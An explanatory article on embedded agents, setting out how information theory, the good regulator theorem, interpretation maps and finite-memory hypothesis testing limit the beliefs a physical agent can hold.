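# Embedded agents and the physical encoding of beliefs

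## Agents inside their environment: the concepts needed

An embedded agent sits inside its environment and is made of the same kinds of physical parts. People, bacteria and robots are embedded agents. A computer program that controls machinery is also one, because it exists as electric charges in a chip that takes up space, draws power and can break. Researchers in agent foundations, a field that borrows from decision theory, computer science and physics, use the term to distinguish these agents from the idealised ones in most theories of rational choice.

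An embedded agent has to store its beliefs about the world in some part of itself. A person's belief that the kettle is on is a physical state of their brain, and a robot's estimate of its own position is a pattern of bits in its memory. Standard decision theory treats a belief as a list of probabilities, without specifying where the agent stores the list. If beliefs are physical states, how does that affect which beliefs an agent can hold and what it can achieve with them?

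### Outside the world and inside it

*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) illustrates the contrast with two characters. The first, Alexei, is playing a video game. He sees the game only through the screen and acts on it only through the controller. He can hold the whole game in his mind, along with every other game he might be playing. He never has to think about his own brain, because it is not in the game.

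Emmy lives inside the world she is trying to change. She has no screen or controller separating her from it, and her choice is itself a fact about that world. She is smaller than the world, so she cannot store an accurate, detailed model of it. She can reason about and improve herself, but she is made of ordinary parts that can change or work against each other.

Demski and Garrabrant call agents like Alexei "dualistic". Their main example is AIXI, computer scientist Marcus Hutter's mathematical model of an ideal agent. AIXI starts with a probability for every environment that a computer program could simulate, and gives shorter programs more weight. It drops the programs that its observations contradict, then picks the action with the highest expected reward over those that remain. Every environment AIXI considers is computable, but no program can carry out AIXI's own calculation, so AIXI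 could never be part of any of the worlds it reasons about.

*Embedded World-Models*, by the same two researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, lists what an agent gains by being larger than its environment. Such an agent can hold an exact model of the environment, think through the consequences of every course of action and, when uncertain, consider every possible version of the environment at once. An embedded agent can do none of these things in any straightforward way, if only because a complete model of the world would have to include a complete model of the agent. An embedded agent also has trouble with Bayesian learning, the standard account of how evidence should change beliefs. Bayesian learning begins with a large set of possible worlds and rules some of them out. Many of its guarantees assume that the set includes the true world, but Emmy may be unable to store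 even one complete candidate.

*The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis* (Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues, 2025) formalizes the difference in size between an agent and its environment. It models the environment as an unbounded computation in which every location follows the same local rule. Its example is Conway's Game of Life, an infinite grid of black and white squares where a square's next colour depends only on its own colour and those of its eight neighbours. The agent is a finite patch of such a world that takes in inputs at its boundary, updates its internal state and produces outputs.

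In ordinary reinforcement learning, where a program learns from rewards by trial and error, a designer can in principle keep enlarging the agent until it outgrows its environment. That is impossible in this model because the environment contains the agent and much more. Lewandowski and colleagues prove that the size of the agent's internal state space limits its capacity, so there are always sequences of inputs and outputs it cannot produce. For example, a patch of 100 squares can never have more than 2¹⁰⁰ possible states.

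### Belief, entropy and mutual information

A belief here is a probability distribution, which assigns a number to each way things might be, with the numbers adding up to 1. Suppose a warehouse robot is looking for a parcel in one of four rooms, and gives rooms A, B, C and D the probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8. It searches room A and finds nothing. The probability of A drops to zero and the others double, to 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4. An *encoded belief* is the physical state of the robot's memory together with the rule for reading that state as these numbers.

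*Shannon entropy* is the average number of bits needed to say which state occurred, given a probability distribution over the states:

H(X) = Σ p(x) log₂ (1/p(x))

For the robot's first belief, an efficient code would use one binary digit for room A, two for B, and three each for C and D. The average length is 1/2 × 1 + 1/4 × 2 + 1/8 × 3 + 1/8 × 3 = 1.75 bits. It would be 2 bits if the four rooms were equally likely, and zero if the robot were certain of the room. An unsuccessful search of room A, the most likely room, lowers the robot's entropy by only a quarter of a bit, to 1.5 bits.

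*Mutual information* is the number of bits by which knowing one variable reduces the entropy of another. Take a valve that is open half the time, and a robot with a single memory cell that records the valve's position through a sensor. The sensor errs one time in ten, whichever way the valve is set. The joint probabilities are then:

| | Memory holds 1 ("open") | Memory holds 0 ("closed") |
|---|---|---|
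| Valve open | 0.45 | 0.05 |
| Valve closed | 0.05 | 0.45 |

The valve alone has an entropy of 1 bit, and so does the memory cell. If the two were unrelated, the pair would have 2 bits. The table gives 1.47 bits, and the shortfall is the mutual information:

I(X;M) = H(X) + H(M) − H(X,M) = 1 + 1 − 1.47 = 0.53 bits

Reading the memory cell therefore reduces a person's uncertainty about the valve from 1 bit to 0.47 bits. With a perfect sensor, the mutual information would be 1 bit. If the sensor were unplugged and the cell were set by a coin toss, all four entries would be 0.25 and the mutual information would be zero.

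Now let the robot copy its memory cell into a second cell, with a copying process that also errs one time in ten. The second cell agrees with the valve 82 per cent of the time (either both steps went right or both went wrong), and its mutual information with the valve is only 0.32 bits. This is a case of the *data-processing inequality*. If a second record M′ comes from the first record M alone, with no further contact with the source X, then

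I(X;M′) ≤ I(X;M)

A perfect copy would preserve all 0.53 bits. No calculation on the first cell could produce more than that, so the robot has to look at the valve again to learn more about it. Calculation can't add information about the source, but it can turn information into a form the agent can act on, as when someone decodes a scrambled message.

### Information in a single string

Entropy and mutual information, as defined so far, are properties of probability distributions. A single memory state, such as 01101, has no Shannon entropy until we specify a distribution over the states the memory might have been in. *Kolmogorov complexity* doesn't require a distribution. The Kolmogorov complexity of a string x, written K(x), is the length in bits of the shortest program that outputs x on a fixed universal computer, meaning a computer that can run any program.

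Two strings of a million bits each can require programs of very different lengths. If one string is "01" repeated 500,000 times, a program that outputs it needs only an instruction to repeat and the number 500,000. By a bound in *Foundations of algorithmic thermodynamics* (Ebtekar and Hutter, 2023), writing down that number takes about 27 bits, plus a fixed overhead that does not grow with the string. If the other string records a million coin tosses, almost certainly no program for it is much shorter than one that quotes the string in full, which takes a million bits and perhaps 40 more to mark the string's length. There are too few short programs for most strings to have one. Fewer than one in 500,000 strings of this length have a program at least 20 bits shorter than the string itself.

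Kolmogorov complexity depends on the choice of computer, but only up to a constant, roughly the length of a program that translates from one computer's language to the other's. It is also uncomputable. We can lower our estimate by finding shorter programs for a string, but we can never be sure we have found the shortest, because some shorter candidates may still be running.

The corresponding measure of shared information is *algorithmic mutual information*, the number of bits by which having one string shortens the shortest description of another. Up to small corrections it is

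I(x:y) = K(x) + K(y) − K(x,y)

where K(x,y) is the complexity of the two strings together. Two copies of the coin-toss string share about a million bits, since whoever has described the first needs almost nothing more to describe the second. Two separate runs of tosses share next to nothing. Two copies of the repetitive string match at every position and yet share very little, because there was so little to describe in the first place.

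A version of the data-processing inequality still holds. Ebtekar and Hutter state it as an identity in which the information that a pair of records carries about a source equals, up to a constant, the information one record carries plus what the other adds. A short program therefore cannot turn one record into another that carries appreciably more information about the source.

### Why entropy can fall only in part of the world

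The laws of classical mechanics are deterministic and reversible, so the exact present state of the world fixes its past as well as its future. Two different exact states therefore cannot lead to the same later state, because that later state would have two pasts. Ebtekar and Hutter conclude that nothing ever creates or destroys information about the exact state.

Reversibility limits how even an instruction as simple as "close the valve, whatever position it is in" can be carried out. Suppose the world contains only the valve and one *blank* memory cell, meaning a cell in a known standard state, here 0, that is available for recording something new. The instruction as it stands would send both (open, 0) and (closed, 0) to (closed, 0), which is not reversible. A reversible process can instead send (open, 0) to (closed, 1) and leave (closed, 0) unchanged. The valve's entropy then falls from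 1 bit to zero and the memory cell's rises from zero to 1 bit, so the total stays the same.

In a 2025 post, Daniel C, who works with Ebtekar, classifies the ways an agent can remove entropy from part of its environment without reducing the total. The agent can push the entropy into its surroundings as waste heat or take it into its own memory, as in the example. It can also use an existing correlation. If the memory cell matches the valve from the start, the only possible states are (open, 1) and (closed, 0), which the agent can map to (closed, 1) and (closed, 0). The valve is then certainly closed, and entropy has not risen anywhere. The total was only 1 bit to begin with, because the valve and memory shared 1 bit of mutual information.

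The discussion so far concerns exact states, whose total entropy stays constant, but the second law of thermodynamics describes an entropy that tends to rise in any isolated system. *Coarse-graining* reconciles the two. It divides a system's possible exact states into cells and treats each cell as a single state. For example, describing ten coins on a table only by the number of heads puts 252 exact arrangements in the cell "five heads" and one in the cell "no heads". Physicists also coarse-grain when they describe a gas by its temperature and pressure, or round each particle's position and momentum to a fixed precision.

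In a simple example, a system has four exact states, where 1 and 2 form the cell Left and 3 and 4 form the cell Right. At each step, the law of motion swaps states 2 and 3 and leaves 1 and 4 unchanged. The system starts in Left, equally likely to be in state 1 or state 2. One step later, it is equally likely to be in state 1 or state 3, so the exact entropy is still 1 bit. But for an observer who sees only the cells, the system was certain to be in Left and is now equally likely to be in Left or Right, so the entropy of the cell has risen from zero to 1 bit.

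A second step would bring the system back to Left, and the extra bit would vanish. Large physical systems practically never behave like this, and derivations of the second law exclude it by assuming that the coarse-graining is *Markovian*, which means that the probabilities for the next cell depend only on the present cell, not on how the system got there. Ebtekar and Hutter rely on this assumption throughout, and they acknowledge that nobody has worked out in general when it holds, even approximately. The entropy of the whole system cannot fall under the exact description, and where the assumption holds, it tends not to fall under the coarse one either, so an agent can lower entropy only in some part of the world.

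### Optimisation as entropy reduction

This suggests a physical definition of what agents do. Daniel C uses *optimisation* to mean bringing a subsystem from many possible states into few, and the fall in the subsystem's entropy measures the amount of optimisation. A competent builder, for example, turns nearly any arrangement of materials on a site into the house on the plans. If there are 1,024 equally likely arrangements at the start and 4 at the end, the entropy falls from 10 bits to 2, and the builder has done 8 bits of optimisation.

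The definition doesn't depend on which states the agent prefers. A landslide also removes 8 bits if it leaves the same materials in one of four heaps of rubble, wherever they lay before. Some goals require more entropy. Card players want the dealer to shuffle a new pack thoroughly, which raises the entropy of the cards' order from zero to about 226 bits.

The measure of optimization in Yudkowsky's *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008) depends on preferences. It ranks all possible outcomes from best to worst, finds the fraction at least as good as the one that occurred, and takes the base-two logarithm of one over that fraction. A house that ranks fourth among 1,024 outcomes scores 8 bits, while rubble at the bottom of the ranking scores zero.

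Yudkowsky also explains how things can improve by this measure without violating the second law. Suppose a switch decides whether the world is saved or destroyed, and nobody knows how it is set. Forcing it to the right setting means dumping a bit of entropy somewhere else, perhaps as a photon of waste heat, but people care about the switch, not the photon. *Towards Measures of Optimisation*, a 2023 review of several such proposals, similarly uses a preference ordering or numerical score over outcomes, and a default distribution for what would happen if the agent did nothing.

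Plain entropy reduction doesn't require ranking outcomes, which makes it easier to connect with the physics of memory and measurement. It measures how tightly an agent can control a system, but not whether the result is good.

Daniel C claims that an agent's beliefs must be physically encoded within the agent, and that this encoding has a definite amount of algorithmic mutual information with the environment. On this view, that amount objectively determines the agent's capacity for optimisation.

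## What makes a physical state a belief

The mutual information between a memory and the world depends on how the memory's physical state varies with the world, not on the rule used to interpret that state as probabilities. A memory can therefore carry a lot of information about the world and still encode a false belief.

### Correlation and representation

The robot in the valve example has a memory cell that matches the valve nine times in ten, so the two share 0.53 bits of information. Under an accurate rule, a 1 means a 90 per cent probability that the valve is open, and a 0 means a 90 per cent probability that it is closed. Suppose a programmer mixes up the labels, so that the robot's software reads a 1 as "certainly closed" and a 0 as "certainly open". The robot is now completely confident and wrong nine times in ten, but the cell still shares 0.53 bits with the valve because their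 joint probabilities haven't changed.

A memory can also correlate with something it doesn't represent. If the valve feeds a tank that is full exactly when the valve is open, the cell also shares 0.53 bits of information with the tank. The reading rule gives probabilities only for the valve, so the robot has no belief about the tank. An engineer who knew about the pipe could still learn about the tank from the robot's memory.

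A belief also does not need to be correlated with what it is about. If the cell jams at 1, a robot with the accurate rule still assigns a 90 per cent probability to "open", even though the mutual information falls to zero.

A designer's intentions might determine which rule for reading beliefs from a robot's physical state is correct, but a bacterium has no designer. One proposal is to judge a rule by looking at how the physical state changes when evidence arrives.

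### Interpretation maps

*Interpreting Dynamical Systems as Bayesian Reasoners* (Virgo, Biehl and McGregor, 2021) starts with a machine that has internal states and receives inputs. The machine's physics fixes γ(y′ | y, s), the probability of moving from state y to state y′ on input s. An *interpretation map* ψ assigns each internal state a probability distribution over hypotheses about the outside world, so ψ(h | y) is the probability it assigns to hypothesis h when the machine is in state y. The interpretation also includes a model φ(s | h), which gives the probability of each input s if h is true.

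There are then two ways to get from an old state and a new input to a new belief. An observer can read the old state as a distribution and update it by Bayes' rule, or wait for the machine to change state and read the new one. An interpretation is *consistent* if both routes always give the same answer. In the simplest case, where the truth about h doesn't change over time, this means that whenever γ(y′ | y, s) > 0,

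ψ(h | y) φ(s | h) = P(s | y) ψ(h | y′) for every h

Here P(s | y) = Σ ψ(h | y) φ(s | h), summed over the hypotheses h, is the probability the interpretation assigns to input s before it arrives. Dividing both sides by P(s | y) gives Bayes' rule in its usual form. If the hidden state of the world can change, the left side becomes the joint probability of receiving input s and h being the next hidden state.

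When P(s | y) is zero, both sides are zero, so the condition holds whatever the machine does. Virgo and colleagues describe a machine with three states, which they read as "undecided", "certain of the first hypothesis" and "certain of the second". If the machine is certain of the first hypothesis and receives an input that only the second allows, it can jump to another state at random without breaking the condition.

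### A device that counts coin tosses

Another of their examples is a device that counts heads and tails. Its state is a pair of whole numbers (i, j), which we can start at (1, 1). Heads adds 1 to i and tails adds 1 to j. Let h be the coin's unknown probability of landing heads. The interpretation reads each state as a Beta distribution, a standard family of distributions over numbers between 0 and 1:

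ψ(h | i, j) = hⁱ⁻¹ (1 − h)ʲ⁻¹ / B(i, j)

The constant B(i, j) makes the total probability 1. At (1, 1) the distribution is flat, so every bias is equally likely. After three heads and one tail the state is (4, 2), which stands for the density 20h³(1 − h), with a mean of 2/3.

Suppose the next toss is heads. By Bayes' rule, we multiply the density by h, the probability of heads given the bias, and divide by 2/3, the probability of heads before the toss. The result is 30h⁴(1 − h). The device has moved to (5, 2), and B(5, 2) is 1/30, so reading the new state gives the same density. The two densities match after heads in any state (i, j) because B(i + 1, j) equals B(i, j) times i/(i + j), and i/(i + j) is the probability of heads in that state. Tails works the same way.

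This device needs unlimited room to count. Suppose instead that each count stops at 16, and the device is at (16, 4) when another heads arrives. The state stays where it is, so the condition now requires

ψ(h | 16, 4) × h = 0.8 × ψ(h | 16, 4) for every h

This holds at h = 0.8 and fails at every other bias strictly between 0 and 1. Bayes' rule would raise the mean from 0.8 to 17/21 (about 0.81), but the device's reading doesn't change.

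That error is small, but later ones add up. If the coin lands heads 80 per cent of the time, the heads count reaches its maximum after about 19 tosses, while the tails count keeps rising until it reaches its own maximum after about 75. From then on the device stays at (16, 16). Under the Beta reading, that state represents strong evidence that the coin is fair.

Even the unlimited counter can be consistent but wrong, because the consistency condition does not involve the true environment. If someone feeds it strictly alternating heads and tails, its reading converges on independent tosses of a fair coin. Each update is correct given the model, but the model cannot represent the alternation.

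The counter also has more than one consistent interpretation. Suppose the only hypotheses are that the coin lands heads 75 per cent of the time and that it lands heads 25 per cent of the time. Each heads then triples the odds on the first hypothesis, and each tails divides them by three, so only the difference between the counts matters. State (4, 2) stands for a 90 per cent probability that the coin favours heads. This interpretation and the Beta interpretation both pass the test, and no measurement of the device's internal workings could favour either. Virgo and colleagues leave open whether something outside the device, such as its designer's purpose or its evolutionary history, could favour one of them.

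The condition excludes many interpretations. Suppose that, on any input, a machine could move from any state to any other. Some input must have positive probability under the belief assigned to the current state. Since any state could follow that input, all states must have the same posterior, and the machine's "belief" never varies. A non-trivial interpretation of a finite machine therefore requires some transitions to be impossible.

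Taken strictly, this is a problem for real hardware. If every bit in a memory has some tiny chance of flipping at any moment, no transition is impossible, so the memory would hold no non-trivial beliefs. Virgo and colleagues expect similar conditions to exist for approximate updating, which physical memories would need.

### Must a good regulator have a model?

In *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs* (2022), Biehl and Virgo extended interpretation maps from systems that only observe, like the coin counter, to systems that also act. They check whether a system's physical dynamics fit both a set of beliefs and the best actions given those beliefs. A natural next question is whether success at a task guarantees that such an interpretation exists.

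Conant and Ashby (1970) made a famous earlier claim of this kind in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System*. They consider a regulator whose response combines with an event in the rest of the system to produce an outcome. For example, a pheasant's flight and a hunter's aim together determine whether the shot hits. They call regulation successful when the entropy of the outcome is as low as possible, so a hunter who always misses does as well as one who always hits.

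The proof starts with a regulator that, for the same event, sometimes responds in a way that leads to outcome A and sometimes in a way that leads to outcome B. Shifting probability towards whichever outcome is more common overall would lower the entropy, so this regulator isn't optimal. An optimal regulator therefore produces a single outcome for each event. If several responses lead to that outcome, the regulator can always use the same one, so the simplest optimal regulator's response is a function of the event.

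In Conant and Ashby's good regulator theorem, a "model" is just a function from events in the system to the regulator's responses, and it can be constant if one response works for every event. Conant and Ashby acknowledge that other optimal regulators, which they call unnecessarily complex, need not be models. John Wentworth, in *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*, calls their paper's title and summary perhaps the most misleading he has seen in mathematics. His version adds a memory, where the regulator must store a summary of its data before it learns which task it will face. If enough different tasks are possible, the summary must keep everything the data reveals about the system.

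*A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents* (Virgo, Biehl and colleagues, 2025) assumes that the agent and its environment change in discrete steps and without randomness. An observer chooses a *good set*, the combinations of agent state and environment state that count as success. The agent is a good regulator if the good set contains a *regulating set*, a non-empty set of combinations that the agent and environment never leave once they have entered it.

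For example, suppose a room warms by one degree per step while its thermostat is On and cools by one degree per step while it is Off. After each step, a sensor reports "cold" at 20° or below and "warm" at 21° or above, and the thermostat switches On for cold and Off for warm. The good set contains every combination of thermostat state and room temperature from 19° to 22°. One regulating set is (On, 19°), (On, 20°), (Off, 21°) and (Off, 22°), because each combination leads to another in the set.

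To find the thermostat's beliefs, we collect the temperatures that appear alongside each of its states. On stands for "the room is at 19° or 20°", and Off for "the room is at 21° or 22°". These beliefs are sets of possibilities without probabilities. If the thermostat is On, a step of heating turns 19° or 20° into 20° or 21°, and a report of "cold" then leaves only 20°. The thermostat stays On, so its belief is still "19° or 20°", which is less precise than the evidence allows. The theorem permits this loss of information as long as the new belief includes every possibility that the evidence leaves open.

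Virgo and colleagues prove that a collection of combinations is closed in this way exactly when the beliefs read from it update consistently. So an agent is a good regulator if and only if an observer can interpret it as having consistent beliefs according to which its goal is always met. Unlike the 1970 result, this one covers every good regulator, however complicated, including agents that see only part of their environment. Baltieri and colleagues had found a related link between control theory and belief updating in *A Bayesian Interpretation of the Internal Model Principle* (2025), but only for controllers that fully observe the system they control.

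The new theorem has its own limitations. It is not obvious how to extend it to random systems. The beliefs it describes have no probabilities, so it can't be used to calculate how many bits of information an agent needs for a given amount of control. These beliefs also depend on the observer's choice of regulating set. For example, the combinations (On, 20°) and (Off, 21°) form a regulating set on their own, and under that choice the same thermostat is always certain of the exact temperature.

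### The triviality objection

If interpretations are this easy to find, we may learn very little from them. Virgo and colleagues give the example of a doorstop, which has only one state and works by staying in place. Their theorem assigns it a belief, roughly "the world is in one of the states in which this door stays open", and that belief never changes because the doorstop has no other state.

In *A Triviality Worry for the Internal Model Principle*, Thobani (2024) had already raised this objection to Conant and Ashby's theorem and a related principle in control theory. He argues that their definition of an internal model also covers systems that don't use one, and that the theorems therefore provide no evidence that good performance requires internal models. On his account, a real model makes predictions that represent variables in the target system, and the agent can use those predictions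 to guide its behaviour. A coin counter on a shelf, connected to nothing, would fail the second requirement even though its Beta reading is consistent.

Virgo and colleagues respond by accepting that some models are trivial. They contrast the doorstop with a detective, who interviews witnesses and eliminates suspects. Under the theorem, the detective has beliefs too, but those beliefs change with each clue, and the detective's success depends on the changes. Most systems fall between the two. Virgo and colleagues conclude that any theorem under which every good regulator has a model must accommodate doorstops, and that Conant and Ashby were wrong to infer that designers must always begin by building a model.

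This answers the charge of inconsistency but concedes most of Thobani's point. A system can admit an interpretation without having beliefs in a meaningful sense, and Virgo and colleagues offer no measure of how trivial an interpretation is. Mutual information can serve as a partial measure. A doorstop with one state has no entropy, so it shares zero bits with anything, while a two-state thermostat can share at most 1 bit with the room. Requiring a belief state both to update consistently and to correlate with what it represents would exclude the doorstop and the robot with the jammed memory cell.

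### Beliefs ascribed from behaviour

An alternative is to ignore internal states. The philosopher Daniel Dennett described an "intentional stance", in which we predict what something will do by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires. *Formalising the intentional stance 1* (McGregor, timorl and Virgo, 2024) develops a mathematical version that uses only a system's inputs and outputs.

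One account starts with an imagined environment that sends a success signal the system can't see. If the system's behaviour maximises the chance of at least one success, an observer may say that the system believes it is in that environment and wants to succeed there. The observer therefore attributes beliefs and goals together. For example, someone who opens an umbrella may think it is raining and want to stay dry, or think it is sunny and want some shade.

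Ascriptions are even easier to make here than with interpretation maps. For any deterministic behaviour, we can invent an environment in which any departure from it rules out success, so that it is the only optimal behaviour. The mathematical companion paper, *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (2025), proves this and shows that random behaviour can never be uniquely optimal unless the agent's resources are limited. It also questions whether anyone can tell agents from non-agents by behaviour alone. McGregor and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot yet say which ascriptions are better or more natural.

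McGregor and colleagues' framework constrains how ascribed beliefs change, sometimes in a surprising way. Suppose an agent's first step has a 90 per cent chance of bringing success and leading to place X, and otherwise leads to place Y without success. The agent can't tell X from Y. Action A would bring a second success in X, and action B would bring a first success in Y. Only the first success counts, so the agent should choose B, as though it were sure of being in Y. The matching belief update conditions on what the agent has sensed and on not having succeeded yet, even if it already has. They call this *value-laden filtering*. An observer can restore ordinary Bayesian updating by ascribing a slightly different environment, in which success never happens twice.

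Even this rule can fail when an agent's memory is limited. In the absent-minded driver problem, a driver must take the second exit to get home but can't remember whether he has already passed the first. He fails if he always turns off or never does, but tossing a coin at each exit gets him home a quarter of the time. McGregor and colleagues show that no ascription that updates by value-laden filtering fits the best strategy in a problem of this kind.

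We also can't tell from behaviour how an agent stores its beliefs. Two devices could watch the same coin and display the same estimate of its bias, even if one stores only the counts of heads and tails and the other records every toss in order. The same belief ascriptions fit both devices, but the second device's memory shares more information with the sequence of tosses. To find out how much information an encoded belief carries, we have to examine internal states, as researchers do when they use interpretation maps or read beliefs out of trained neural networks.

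## How memory size and self-reference limit beliefs

An agent with b bits of memory has at most 2ᵇ memory states, so it can hold at most 2ᵇ different beliefs, however much evidence it receives. For example, a robot that uses three bits to store the chance of rain can distinguish at most eight probabilities. The rule for reading its memory can assign any eight values to those states, even values as close as 0.5 and 0.500001.

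Beliefs about several questions fill memory quickly. Ten yes-or-no questions have 1,024 combinations of answers, so a full probability distribution over them has 1,023 independent numbers. Storing each number as one of 256 levels takes 8,184 bits in total. For thirty questions, the same method takes about a gigabyte. An agent that treats the thirty questions as unrelated needs only thirty numbers, but it can't represent any connection between the answers.

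The mutual information between a memory and the world also can't exceed the memory's entropy, which is at most b bits. But this limit alone doesn't determine how confident the agent can be, since a single bit is enough to record "certainly open". The confidence an agent can justify depends on how its memory changes as evidence arrives.

### Telling two coins apart

In *Learning with Finite Memory*, Hellman and Cover (1970) worked out how low the long-run probability of a wrong guess can be for an agent that chooses between two hypotheses using a memory with m states. The agent receives an endless series of independent observations, which all follow either a known distribution P₀ or a known distribution P₁. After each observation, a fixed rule, which may be randomized, picks the next memory state from the current state and the new observation. A second fixed rule turns each state into a guess.

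The answer depends on the strongest evidence that a single observation can provide. Let L be the largest value of P₀/P₁ for any observation, l the smallest, and γ = L/l. If the two hypotheses are equally likely at the start, the lowest achievable error is

P* = 1 / (1 + √(γᵐ⁻¹))

Suppose a coin lands heads either 60 or 40 per cent of the time. The likelihood ratio is 1.5 for heads and 2/3 for tails. Dividing the first by the second gives a γ of 2.25, so the lowest error with m memory states is 1/(1 + 1.5ᵐ⁻¹).

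| Memory states | Bits | Error of a simple counter | Lowest achievable error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 4 | 2 | 0.31 | 0.23 |
| 8 | 3 | 0.16 | 0.055 |
| 16 | 4 | 0.038 | 0.0023 |
| 32 | 5 | 0.0015 | 0.0000035 |

With two memory states, the agent can do no better than remember the last toss, so it is no more accurate after endless tosses than after one. With eight states, it is about as accurate in the long run as a majority vote over 60 tosses.

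The simple counter in the table moves up one state for heads and down one for tails, and stays put if it is already at the end. Hellman and Cover improved it by making the two end states hard to leave. When the memory is in the top state and the coin lands tails, it moves down only with some small probability, such as 1 in 100. The bottom state works the same way for heads. The memory therefore spends nearly all its time in the end states, where its guesses are most reliable. Lowering the probability of leaving brings the error closer to the limit, but the memory then takes longer to leave the wrong end state if it reaches that one first. If the probability is zero, the memory stays forever in whichever end state it reaches first, so in general no machine attains the limit exactly.

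The capped counter of heads and tails described earlier uses 8 bits, but it finishes in the same state for either of these coins. A 4-bit memory whose end states are hard to leave is wrong about once in 440 guesses.

### Why more evidence doesn't help

Berg, Ordentlich and Shayevitz (2023), in *Statistical Inference with Limited Memory*, outline the proof that no rule can do better than the limit. For each memory state i, let λᵢ be the long-run share of time the memory spends in state i under P₀, divided by the share under P₁. This ratio measures how strongly finding the memory in state i favours P₀.

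Number the states in order of increasing λ and draw a line between state i and state i + 1. In the long run, the memory must cross this line upwards as often as downwards. Replacing P₁ by P₀ multiplies the probability of any single transition by at least l and at most L. The upward traffic under P₀ is therefore at most λᵢL times the upward traffic under P₁, and the downward traffic is at least λᵢ₊₁l times as large. Since the two directions must balance under each hypothesis,

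λᵢ₊₁ / λᵢ ≤ L / l = γ

There are m − 1 steps from the lowest state to the highest, so the likelihood ratios of the two extreme states differ by a factor of at most γᵐ⁻¹. For eight states and our coin, that factor is about 292. The best machine splits it evenly between the two ends, so each end state is about 17 times more likely under one hypothesis than under the other.

Finite memory therefore limits how confident an agent can justifiably be, even with unlimited data. The shares of time add up to 1 under both hypotheses, so some state must have a ratio of 1 or less, which means no state can have a ratio above γᵐ⁻¹. An agent with eight states and no initial preference can never justify more than 99.7 per cent confidence in either coin. If it balances its errors between the two coins, it reaches 94.5 per cent. An agent with enough memory to count the results would typically have odds of about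 10³⁵ to 1 after 1,000 tosses. If a programmer labelled the eight-state agent's top state "99.99 per cent", the agent would be wrong far more often than the label implies.

A small memory can also make a strong initial opinion impossible to revise usefully. Hellman and Cover's general formula, for initial probabilities π₀ and π₁, is

P* = (2√(π₀π₁γᵐ⁻¹) − 1) / (γᵐ⁻¹ − 1)

It applies when γᵐ⁻¹ is at least as large as the ratio of the larger initial probability to the smaller. Suppose the agent starts 90 per cent sure that the coin favours heads, so the ratio is 9. With three states, γᵐ⁻¹ is only about 5, and the agent does best to ignore the coin forever and accept a 10 per cent chance of error. A fourth state makes the tosses useful, but only reduces the error to 9.9 per cent.

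The cap disappears if one observation can settle the question, in which case γ is infinite. For example, if a coin is either fair or two-headed, a single tails shows that it is fair, and one bit is enough to remember that tails came up.

### Clocks, random choices and opponents

The update rule in this theorem can't depend on the number of observations so far. If it could, a tiny memory would be enough. Cover had earlier found a four-state procedure whose guess eventually becomes correct and stays correct, and Koplowitz later reduced the number of states to three.

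Cover's procedure divides the tosses into blocks that slowly get longer, and checks alternately for a block of all heads and a block of all tails. One bit holds the current guess, which changes only after such a block, and another records whether every toss in the current block has matched so far. If the i-th block of each kind contains about log₂ i tosses, a coin that lands heads 60 per cent of the time produces an all-heads block with probability i⁻⁰·⁷⁴ and an all-tails block with probability i⁻¹·³². The heads probabilities have an infinite sum and the tails probabilities a finite one, so all-heads blocks keep occurring forever while all-tails blocks eventually stop.

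To use this procedure, the agent has to know which block it is in. Counting up to n observations takes about log₂ n bits, so a fixed memory eventually runs out. Hirschler and Cover's *A Finite Memory Test of the Irrationality of the Parameter* (1975) shows that if the agent has a clock that doesn't count toward its memory, eight memory states are enough to decide whether a coin's bias is rational, with only finitely many mistakes, except for a negligible set of irrational biases. Berg and colleagues exclude such clocks because they lead to strange results like this one. An embedded agent could still read a wall clock, but part of the memory it relies on would then be outside the agent.

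The best machines also need a source of randomness to make exits from their end states rare. Hellman and Cover (1971), in *On Memory Saved by Randomization*, proved that for any memory size there are problems on which every deterministic machine of that size does little better than guessing, while a two-state machine with random transitions is almost always right. But Hellman (1972), in *The Effects of Randomization on Finite-Memory Decision Schemes*, showed that for any given problem, a deterministic machine can make up for the lack of randomness with a fixed number of extra bits, regardless of memory size.

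Hellman and Cover also assumed that the coin keeps the same bias. In *Memory Constrained Adversarial Hypothesis Testing*, Managoli and Prabhakaran (2026) replaced the fixed bias with an opponent who sees every past toss and memory state and chooses a new bias before each toss. Under one hypothesis the opponent must choose a bias of, say, 60 per cent heads or more, and under the other 40 per cent or less. The worst-case error is still 1/(1 + 1.5ᵐ⁻¹), so the opponent gains nothing over keeping the bias at 60 or 40 per cent. For other sets of choices, the paper's bounds determine the error to within the effect of one extra memory state.

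### Biases from using memory well

An agent that makes the best use of a small memory can look irrational. Wilson (2014), in *Bounded Memory and Biases in Information Processing*, studied a decision-maker with finite memory who receives a series of signals and must act when the series ends. Each period, there is a fixed chance that it ends. Using the memory optimally leads to "stickiness" (a reluctance to change one's mind), confirmation bias and polarised beliefs. Hu, an economist at the University of Bristol, notes that Wilson's decision-maker responds only to the most extreme signals.

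In the eight-state coin machine, for example, an agent in state 8, the top state, ignores 99 out of 100 tails. Suppose two agents start in states 7 and 2, and both see heads, tails, tails, heads. The first agent moves up to 8 and almost certainly ignores both tails, so it ends in state 8. The second moves through 3 and 2 to 1 and almost certainly ignores the final heads, so it ends in state 1. Both agents have become more confident in opposite directions, even though the tosses favour neither coin.

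Wilson's result means that we can't infer from these biases alone that an agent is using its memory badly, though it doesn't show that people have the biases because their memories are small.

The best design also depends on whether the world changes. In a changing world, old evidence loses its value, and a memory state that is hard to leave can keep the agent at an outdated belief. Monte and Said (2010), in *Learning in Hidden Markov Models with Bounded Memory*, found that the best symmetric rule for tracking a changing condition can be deterministic, unlike the rules for a fixed one. A later version of the paper identifies environments in which an agent can do no better with more than two memory states. Extra states can hurt if the agent has to use them.

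### When partial knowledge takes more room than the answer

Unlimited data can't overcome the coin limit, but in other problems an agent with little memory can succeed if it waits for enough data. The best-known example is *parity learning*, in which the agent has to find a hidden string of d bits. Each observation gives it a random selection of positions in the string and the parity of the bits there, which is whether the number of 1s is even or odd.

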